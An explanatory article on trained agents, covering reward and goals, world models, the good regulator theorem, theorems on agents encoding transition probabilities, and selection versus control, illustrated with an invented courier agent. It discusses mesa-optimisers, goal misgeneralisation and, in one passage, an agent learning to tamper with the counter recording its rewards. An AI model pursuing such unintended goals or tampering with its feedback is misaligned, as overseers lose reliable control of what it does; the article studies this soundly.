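# World models, internal search and imprecise goals in trained agents

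## Trained agents and the goals that training does not state

A trained agent is a computer system that acts in a real or simulated environment by following a rule learned from experience rather than written by hand. Engineers supply a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights), a way of scoring its behaviour or examples to copy, and a procedure that changes the weights until the scores improve. Many robots and game-playing programs are trained this way, as are the language models that browse the web and write code for users.

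Trained agents often look purposeful. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But training supplies only scores or examples, not a stated goal. Researchers have to find out after training what information the system has about its surroundings, whether it uses that information to plan, and what the plans are for.

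### A courier in a town of 1,000 junctions

An invented example introduces the basic terms. A courier agent works in a simulated town of 1,000 junctions. In each episode, or run of the task, the agent starts at some junction with a parcel and a list of what stands where, such as the customer at junction 640, a bakery at 212 and a blue door at 640. The list leaves out the streets, so the agent has to learn from experience which junctions are connected. The customer waits somewhere new each episode but always at a blue door, and the town never has more than one. The door is always blue only because the simulator's programmer drew one picture of a customer's house and reused it. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the parcel reaches the customer and 0 at all other moments.

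The state of the town is everything that affects what happens next, such as where the courier, parcel and customer are and which streets are closed for roadworks. The agent receives only an observation of the state, which consists of the list and the view from where it stands. A closed street three corners away is part of the state but not part of the observation. An action is either choosing a street out of the junction or handing over the parcel.

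A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and in a trained agent the network is the policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, which is the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the task $g$. At one corner, the courier's policy might assign a probability of 50% to turning left, 30% to turning right and 20% to going straight on. The task is an input, like the history, so if the designers type "take this to the customer", how those words affect the courier's actions depends entirely on its training.

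An agent receives rewards step by step and is judged by their total over time. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers most often study the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less: $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward after $t$ moves and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for a delivery counts as about 0.82 after 20 moves and about 0.67 after 40. Shorter routes therefore score higher, even though the designers specified nothing about routes.

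A loss works the same way in reverse, as a number that training lowers. Engineers usually use one when they have examples for the network to copy. In behaviour cloning, which Zhu describes, they collect records of what skilled couriers did and train the network to give those actions a high probability. The loss is $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The records include the turns each courier took but not the reasons for them.

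How does a score change a network? In the simplest method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works from rewards, the agent acts for one episode, and the procedure then changes the weights for every action $a_t$ that the agent took:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases the probability of that action in that situation. The return $G$ and a fixed step size $\alpha$ scale the change. Suppose the network keeps one score for each turning at the corner described above and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the courier turns left and the episode ends in a delivery, a single update with $\alpha$ and $G$ both equal to 1 raises the probability of left from 50% to about 68%.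 If the parcel had never arrived, $G$ would have been 0 and the weights would not have changed. Over millions of episodes, turns that tend to come before deliveries become common and the others become rare. The engineers then freeze the weights, and the courier keeps delivering whether or not anyone still calculates rewards.

The update contains no description of a customer. It changes whichever weights can make a turn more probable, and those weights may respond to the customer's entry on the list, the blue door's entry, or both.

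### Training with a model and without one

The update just described is model-free reinforcement learning. In Zhu's account, this kind of learning acquires a policy, or estimates of how much reward to expect from a situation, directly from experience. Model-based reinforcement learning also learns or uses a predictor of the environment and tries out actions in it. A model-based courier would first use data from its drives to fit such a predictor ("the north street from junction 412 leads to 413") and then simulate deliveries with it.

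According to *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent with a model needs fewer real trials, but errors in the model pass into the policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, says such errors are a particular problem inside an optimisation process. In the town, for example, if the predictor wrongly contains a short cut through the park, every route through the park looks fast, and a planner that picks the fastest-looking route will pick one of those.

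The same textbook distinguishes methods that plan with a learned model from methods that use one only to speed up the model-free learning of a policy. In the second case, the engineers can discard the model when training ends. Sutton and Barto define planning as any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats this definition, which covers both uses. A courier's training may therefore involve a good deal of planning in this wide sense, even if the courier never compares two routes itself.

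"Model-based" and "model-free" are labels for training methods, and they don't reliably indicate what a finished network contains. Even the boundary between the methods is blurry. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, also covers an implicit kind of model-based method, in which end-to-end training replaces separate model learning and planning. A model-free method may also produce a network that contains a model, because acting well can depend on how the environment is laid out, as making good deliveries depends on the layout of the streets. Zhu remarks that effective decisions often require a policy to capture relevant aspects of its environment implicitly. An implicit world model is one that no designer built in but that researchers can recover from the policy or from the activity inside the network.

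The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. For planning, the relevant sense is narrower and means something inside an agent that predicts what follows from a state and an action.

### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

People who say that an agent has the wrong goal can mean different things. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use much the same division and nickname its parts "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

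The last part of the list combines two ideas. A courier may reach customers because something inside it ranks outcomes by whether the customer has the parcel, or this may merely be a convenient way for an onlooker to describe its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two. The "behavioral objective" is the one that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and the "mesa-objective" is the one that a trained system actually uses when it searches among options. Separating them gives the list four entries.

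| Sense of "goal" | In the courier's case | Terms in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | Parcels reach customers soon, in one piece, with nobody hurt on the way | Ideal objective (Shah and colleagues) |
| What the training signal rewards | 1 when the parcel reaches the customer | Design objective (Shah and colleagues); base objective (Hubinger and colleagues) |
| What the trained agent pursues | Unknown: the customer, the blue door, some mixture, or nothing that it represents | Mesa-objective, if the agent searches (Hubinger and colleagues) |
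| What an observer ascribes to it | "It takes parcels to customers" | Revealed objective (Shah and colleagues); behavioural objective (Hubinger and colleagues) |

The courier's reward differs from what its designers want because it leaves out red lights and crushed parcels. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) analyses the relation between preferences and reward mathematically when a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. The designer may observe more than the agent. For example, the courier's designers might watch the customer's face, which none of the courier's inputs shows. In this setting, the reward hypothesis is that some reward ranks any two policies exactly as the designer would. If the hypothesis holds and the designers have found that reward, they can compare couriers perfectly, but the reward does not explain what goes on inside the best one.

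In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes the expectation that a trained agent will seek reward for its own sake. He argues that reward reshapes a network but does not give it an aim. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Training on reward, he argues, favours such agents no more strongly than it favours agents that pursue whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it.

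A later note limits the essay to model-free methods like the update rule above, and Turner grants that some agents may value reward. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that the thesis fails even for these methods, because a trained network can come to run its own learning procedure, which is called meta-learning. Turner's argument is strongest as the logical point that high reward in training does not by itself show that the agent seeks reward, though it does not rule this out.

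*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists three ways a network can acquire a goal that nobody intended, and any of them could happen to a courier. If the designers' software actually rewarded signatures, the courier might learn to collect signatures. It might learn to aim at the counter that records the rewards, since tampering with the feedback can bring high reward under any reward function. Or the reward might correlate with some feature of the surroundings, and the courier might pursue that feature. The blue door is an example of this third way. Hubinger and colleagues described an earlier example, a maze in which every door is red during training, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent later navigates just as skilfully but heads for red things that are not doors, that is goal misgeneralisation.

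An observer outside the network sees only its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Levine considers this increasingly useful for AI agents, though out of place for calculators and compilers. Shah and colleagues similarly define behaviour as consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if one can view it as performing that task well there. The definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally, and several goals may fit at once. In the training town, the courier's behaviour is consistent with both serving customers and visiting blue doors. Without further restriction the notion becomes empty, because even a bottle cap, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

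### Map, plan and destination

Once the courier delivers reliably, we can ask three questions about it. Does it have a street map, that is, a world model of the town? Does it use that map to plan, comparing the predicted results of different routes before it moves? Is its goal to reach the customer or the blue door? The answers to these questions can vary independently.

A courier agent could have a map without using it to plan. Suppose its network correctly predicts where each street leads, perhaps because the engineers trained it to forecast the next view as well as to act. The agent uses these forecasts only to work out which junction it has reached, then makes the turn that has usually led to reward there. Researchers who found this map and concluded that the agent plans would be mistaken.

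A different courier does look ahead. It runs through dozens of routes on its map, scores each and takes the best. This makes it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Yet that objective can be imprecise even when the search is exact. The score may respond to some mix of blue paint, a waiting figure and a doorstep. These always occurred together in training, so any weighting of them picked out the same routes. When the customer waits at a green door, the score will favour one junction or another, but the training signal did not determine which.

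A courier may also work without planning or consulting a map. Suppose its network amounts to a table that gives one turn for every possible pairing of the courier's junction and the customer's. The table has a million entries, and if all of them are right, the parcel always takes the shortest route. We could then predict the courier's behavior perfectly by assuming that it is trying to reach the customer. But the table doesn't represent a customer holding a parcel or compare possible outcomes. It could use the blue door's junction from the list instead of the customer's, and the courier's behavior in training would look the same.

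A wrong map and a wrong goal are also easy to mistake for each other. Levine describes a drone that has the friendly goal of delivering a pizza but a map that marks a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A drone with a correct map and the goal of blocking the highway might do the same. Many combinations of map and goal can produce the same behaviour, so someone who sees only where the drone left the pizza cannot tell whether the map or the goal needs correcting.

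## World models as compressed experience, and whether capable agents must have one

An agent can have a world model in one sense but not in another. A state representation records how things stand now, such as that the courier is at junction 412 with the parcel on board. A transition predictor gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. A belief state is a probability distribution over states the agent cannot see, given everything it has observed so far. Suppose roadworks close the high street on 10% of days, and a queue forms in the next street on 80% of those days and 20% of other days. A courier that meets the queue should raise its probability of a closure from 10% to about 31%.

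Zhu's definition of a world model covers all of these. It includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Others use the term only for transition predictors, so two researchers can agree about how a network works and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

### What a model can leave out

A model is much smaller than the experience behind it. If the courier can choose among three onward streets at every junction, there are about 3.5 billion different drives of 20 moves, but each ends at one of only 1,000 junctions. If two drives end at junction 412 with the same parcel on board and the same knowledge of closures, the best next turn for any given task is the same after both, so the courier loses nothing by storing them as one situation. If only one of the drives had passed the queue,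 the belief states would differ, and merging them would lose useful information.

A model can also merge different states if the difference never matters for its tasks. This is true whenever, for every action, the states give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow a model to leave out even more. Many planning methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted return that a policy can expect from there. They do so by repeatedly looking one step ahead:

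$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the current estimate, the policy $\pi$ picks the action $A$, and the model supplies the reward and the next state $S'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. Such models are interchangeable for that use, even if they differ greatly in other ways.

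Adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of models that are equivalent to the real environment. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast this happens. If the state is just the courier's junction and there are four actions, a model of the town contains 4 million transition probabilities. Ten independent value functions, each combined with four suitably different policies, could still leave about 3.96 million of them free to vary.

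The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One part of its network turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and a new hidden state. A third estimates, from any hidden state, how good the position is and which moves are worth considering. To choose a move, MuZero uses these parts to simulate short sequences of moves, hundreds of them in board games and 50 in Atari games.

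Training unrolls the model for five steps along a recorded game and adjusts the weights so that predicted rewards match observed ones, predicted values match later results, and suggested moves match those the search rated highest. The loss does not compare hidden states with the real board, so the network can represent a position in whatever way helps to predict rewards, values and moves, even if that representation holds too little information to redraw the screen.

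MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect simulator, even in searches of 10 seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a less accurate model.

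The model's accuracy is also uneven. Jinke He and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that it evaluates policies poorly when they are unlike those in its training data. The search partly makes up for this by favouring moves that MuZero's trained policy already suggests, for which the model is more accurate. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) refines the definition of value equivalence, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this refined definition the closest match to MuZero's training objective. The survey adds that a small model may work well for the chosen policies and value functions but still be poor at generating realistic observations.

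### Two doors under one label

A model that is good enough for one goal may be useless for another. Suppose two dead ends lead off junction 304. The left one leads to a green door and the right one to a brown door, and no customer ever lives at either. For deliveries, both dead ends waste the same number of moves and have the same value wherever the customer is. The courier's model can merge them into one "dead end" state, or even swap them, and every calculation about deliveries will still be correct.

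Suppose the designers want a leaflet put through the green door. The value function for this goal is 1 at the green door and 0 at the brown one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, looking one step ahead in the real town gives 0.99 for turning left at junction 304 and 0 for turning right. The swapped model gives the reverse. The merged model must give both turns the same value, because both lead to its single "dead end" state. More planning would not help. The courier would need new experience, or another part of its network that still encodes the colours. In the terms of Grimm and colleagues, adding the leaflet's value function to the set rules out both the swapped model and the merged one.

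The same problem arises with the customer and the blue door. The two were always at the same junction in training, so a model can represent both with one variable without losing any reward. A goal defined on that variable cannot favour the customer over the door.

### The good regulator theorem

Whether a capable agent needs a model at all is an older question. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that it does. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In their set-up, a system $S$ and a regulator $R$ jointly produce an outcome $Z$. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. $S$ includes the bird's flight, $R$ is what happens in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss.

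The measure of success is the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same and 1 bit when it is a fair coin toss. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state of the system, and that these actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the action with the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would lower its entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already makes the entropy as low as it can be. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore produce the same outcome, so it can always take just one of them and do equally well. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a function from the system's states to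 actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". The lookup table from the courier's town, with its million entries, qualifies. If a room stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, a heating controller that never does anything also qualifies as a model of the weather, because a constant output is still a function of the weather. The definition of success is just as odd, since a courier that never delivers a parcel has an outcome entropy of 0 and so counts as fully successful.

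Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem provides no evidence that agents need one. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and offers a different theorem in which the world and the regulator are both computer programs. Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

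### A task that arrives late

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth also objects that the original proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He then changes the problem so that a model is useful.

In his version, the agent first receives data $X$ about the system and stores a summary $M$. Later it receives $Y$, which determines its task, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. He assumes that the agent's decisions are optimal and that it stores no more information than optimal decisions require. He also assumes that the possible tasks vary enough that whenever two sets of data would justify different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different actions.

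For example, the courier drives around in the morning and learns at noon where the parcel has to go. After one kind of morning it should think the high street has a 30% chance of being closed, and after another, 40%. The high street takes 10 minutes when open and 30 when closed, so the expected times are 16 and 18 minutes. If the noon task allows a 17-minute detour, the courier should take the high street after the first kind of morning and the detour after the second, so its memory must distinguish the two. Detours of other lengths would separate other pairs of probabilities.

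Conversely, if two mornings justify exactly the same beliefs, every task has the same best answer after both, so an agent that stores as little as possible will not distinguish them. The summary $M$ therefore corresponds one to one with the belief state, which is the probability distribution over the system's state given the data. The agent may encode the belief state in any form.

The argument depends mostly on the variety of tasks. If the courier only had to choose between the high street and a 17-minute detour, it could store a single bit recording whether the chance of closure was above 35%. The requirement of minimal storage matters less. Ordinary training doesn't impose it, but without it an optimal agent must still distinguish any two beliefs that call for different actions in some task, though it may store other things too. The assumption of exact optimality is harder to accept, since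 no trained network achieves it outside small problems.

### Reading transition probabilities off a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace exact optimality with a limit on how often the agent fails. Their result concerns models that predict transitions between states. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent sees the whole state.

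The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning it takes a goal as an input, as the courier's policy does. A simple goal asks for some state to hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence ("collect the parcel, then cross the bridge, then return to the depot") or join alternatives with "or". The depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

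The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability $P$ that the courier gets across the drawbridge north of junction 412 to junction 413 when it tries. She gives the courier a goal with two alternatives: try the bridge ten times and get across at most $r$ times, or try it ten times and get across more than $r$ times. The courier's first action commits it to one alternative, and an optimal courier commits to the likelier one.

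If $P$ is 0.3, "more than two" has a probability of 62%, so the courier chooses it when $r$ is 2. When $r$ is 3, "at most three" has a probability of 65%, so the courier switches to that option. The switch happens at the median number of crossings, so the investigator concludes that $P$ is about 3 in 10. More attempts give a finer estimate, and she can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state. An imperfect courier may switch too early or too late, which adds to the error.

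Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Some values give a sense of the scale:

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
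| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2,001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

At a depth of 11 the bound is loose, since an estimate for a fair coin could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. When the true probability is 0.01, the permitted error is larger than the probability, so a courier could assume that a bridge which fails once in 100 crossings never fails, and still satisfy the theorem. Greater depth tightens the bound, and even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

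Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, although the environment was tiny.

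A second theorem in the same paper covers myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. The investigator can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy. A myopic courier asked to be at 413 after one move only has to know which street is most likely to lead there, and the same street may be best whether it leads there 40% or 90% of the time.

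Neither theorem settles whether ordinary delivery requires a world model. The goal "eventually reach junction 640" has a depth of 1, for which the bound gives no information, but it isn't myopic either. A courier that turned at random at every corner would achieve it with probability 1, because the goal has no deadline and a random walk in a finite, connected town eventually reaches every junction. The real courier's discounted reward penalises slow routes, but speed doesn't enter into the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents. Whether that follows depends on how much of being "general" consists of skill at long sequences of subgoals.

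### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Randomness makes the investigator's task harder because an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without revealing which was more likely. The proof therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the error bound is wider. For a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises.

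He also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomise. The investigator can offer just two sequences, such as one successful crossing or $k$ failures in a row, instead of joining a huge number of them with "or". If $P$ is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 34% and four have 24%, so the courier's choice changes between $k=3$ and $k=4$. With questions like this, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem, and the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

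Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. In his proof, the policy that does best on the test goals picks an alternative with its first action and then moves at random, since without a deadline it will try the bridge often enough anyway. The agent only has to reason in the first step, when it works out which alternative is likelier. It can also achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to real states that it never sees. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also says that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness. The extension shows that success on these goals requires the right probabilities, but it doesn't establish that an agent working from partial views must model the hidden states.

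According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables affect which others. Transition probabilities alone may not reveal these effects. In the training town, a table of probabilities for the next state can be accurate without showing whether the customer's presence determines the paint or the paint determines where the customer waits, and a courier can plan well there without knowing which is true. If someone repaints the door green, a courier that still finds the customer must treat the paint as something that can change without the customer moving.

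### A model in the policy need not be a model in use

The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require the agent to predict or plan. A lookup table with a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy the definition. The investigator could recover the town's transition probabilities from it, although the table never compares two routes or runs a prediction forward. Whatever process filled in the table would have made the probabilities implicit in its entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Researchers have reported planning inside some trained networks, based on examining the networks' activations.

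The result of Richens and colleagues is still stronger than the older representation theorems of decision theory, which show that an agent with suitably consistent choices behaves as if it held certain beliefs and maximised some utility. Those theorems can ascribe beliefs that are unrelated to the facts. The procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's real probabilities, so an agent that passes the tests must have some source for that information.

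However, the courier need not get this information from its own memory. Suppose the list it receives included how often each drawbridge is down. The courier could then answer every question in the proof correctly by reading the list and doing the arithmetic. The investigator would recover $P$ from its answers even though its network had never stored the number.

This possibility is close to the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), as Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without learned representations. For example, a courier in a town with good signposts could deliver anywhere without a map. Researchers in artificial life have since built many simple agents that manage their tasks with no apparent internal model. The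 theorem about myopic agents is consistent with Brooks's view for tasks that need only the next step. His view is less convincing when an agent must commit to a choice before it can observe anything useful, as the drawbridge courier does with its first action.

### Networks that predict well from a bad map

Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain coherent models. An early and influential case was Othello-GPT, a network similar to a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on move sequences from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity off a network's activations, to recover which pieces stood where. When they changed the activations to alter the represented board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This was good evidence that the network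 had a representation of the board that affected its behaviour, but it didn't show that the network looked ahead.

Another common test was to check whether the network's next move was legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how badly this test can mislead. They imagine a version of Connect-4, the game of dropping discs into seven columns, with 1,000 rows and no end until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A program can therefore score nearly perfectly without having a nearly perfect model of the legal moves, although a perfect score would imply a perfect model of them.

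Their own tests use longer continuations and apply to any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first test checks whether the network treats sequences of moves that lead to the same state alike, by accepting the same continuations after each. The second uses sequences that lead to different states, where the network should accept the continuations that are valid after one and not the other. It catches a network that treats different states as the same.

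Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned records of taxi rides into sequences of directions and trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next turn. The networks proposed a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, it looked little like Manhattan, with streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers forced detours, the networks' ability to plan routes broke down. Networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also performed well despite having incoherent world models.

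These findings are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Getting from one address to another is a goal with a single subgoal, and the theorem guarantees nothing for goals that short. It does imply that a network whose policy yields badly wrong transition probabilities must fail at some longer goals, and the failures on detours are consistent with this.

Vafa and colleagues' *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses another test for a world model: it gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and examines how the network extrapolates. In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its extrapolations didn't follow Newton's laws, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense. Networks that did better on tests of this kind also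 did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the forces failed to emerge, even with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. It looks for the answer in the inductive biases of transformers, meaning the kinds of solution that their design favours. It contrasts Kepler's geometric description of orbits, which predicts where a planet will be, with Newton's account of the forces that move it. A network that only has to continue familiar orbits may predict them just as well with Kepler's description, just as the courier can make the same deliveries after merging the green door with the brown one. The missing distinction starts to matter when the network is asked about the force, or the courier is asked to deliver a leaflet.

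## Searching a model and searching the world

A courier delivering a parcel to junction 640 could compare several routes on an internal map before it moves, or it could set out, follow signposts and turn back at dead ends. People call both methods "search" or "optimisation", but only the first depends on the map being accurate. Researchers have distinguished such methods in two different ways.

### Selection and control

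Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring the power of an optimisation process by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) objects that "space of possibilities" covers two different things.

In selection, a process can produce any option in the space, get feedback on how good it is, and then try another. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice counts. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and usually keeps the changes that improve it. In control, a system gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and moves its fins, and each movement affects both where the missile ends up and which movements can still help. The missile flies only one path, so measuring how small a target it hit requires first deciding which other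 paths were possible.

Demski has no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and he shows that several obvious ones fail. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because chess programs search with only rough evaluations of positions, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also counts a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with fixed but unknown odds as a case of control. Earlier choices don't affect later odds, but every pull wins or loses real money.

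His best candidate is the distinction between offline optimisation, where only the end result matters, and online optimisation, where every outcome matters. By this test, the courier's training is selection, because parcels lost in a simulator don't matter, and its later deliveries are control. But he isn't satisfied with this either, because natural selection seems to run online and he thinks it is obviously a selection process.

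### Where the options are

Wentworth proposed a different criterion in 2021, based on whether the options are in a model or in the world. In search over a model ("search-in-map"), an algorithm compares things in the model, as a route planner compares routes. Search over the world ("search-in-territory") works directly on things in the world, and his examples are a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water flowing downhill.

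The table applies both criteria to six systems. Wentworth himself did not discuss the bottle cap, the plant or the chess program.

| System | Demski's division | Wentworth's division |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Neither, since it has no sensors or actuators | Neither, since it compares and corrects nothing |
| Thermostat | Control | World |
| Guided missile | Control, perhaps with a simple world model | World, while it follows the heat |
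| Plant | Control, with no explicit target anywhere in it | World |
| Chess program | Control of the real game, using selection among moves | Model |
| Natural selection | Selection | World |

The clearest disagreement is about natural selection. Demski calls it selection because it tries many variants and keeps some of them. But it tests real organisms in real surroundings, without using a model. Wentworth adds that evolution does not search the space of DNA sequences, because it samples only a tiny part of it.

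A commenter on Demski's post disputes that evolution is selection. Evolution can only make small changes to existing organisms, and it has no final output. A variant's fitness also depends on earlier variants, which make up much of its environment. Of the four features on Demski's list, only direct feedback on each option clearly applies to evolution.

Demski supposes, without being sure about real missiles, that the missile tracks its target in a simple model and uses a formula to turn the target's position into a steering command. Such a missile would use a model without comparing any options in it. The two divisions therefore concern separate properties: whether a process compares options, and whether it works with predictions or with real things. A chess program compares predictions, evolution compares real organisms, and a thermostat corrects a real temperature without comparing anything.

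Systems of different types can also contain or produce one another. Demski says that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program. In such a system, his distinction becomes Wentworth's. An observer can measure the system's success as a selector by how good the chosen option is according to its model, or its success as a controller by how well things go in the real environment.

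The choice of division matters for the definition of a mesa-optimiser, which covers only trained systems that search internally. Demski doubts that this is the right restriction, since it leaves out controllers that work as well as plants do. A member of Hubinger's team defends the restriction in a reply, arguing that a system that selects will still pick something that scores well on its objective when the input is very different, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. He says he has little confidence in this argument, and that some controllers might behave coherently in a wide range of conditions.

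### A pile of rocks

Wentworth illustrates his distinction with a pile of rocks. Someone wants the rock whose mass is closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. With a balance, she can find it without learning the mass of any rock. She compares each rock with the reference weight and discards it if it is heavier. Otherwise she compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two. For 1,000 rocks this takes up to about 2,000 comparisons, and she has to make up to 2,000 more for the next reference weight.

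Alternatively, she can weigh every rock on a scale and write the masses in a spreadsheet. This takes 1,000 weighings, plus one for each reference weight. She then runs the same procedure on the spreadsheet, which serves as a model, and fetches the winning rock.

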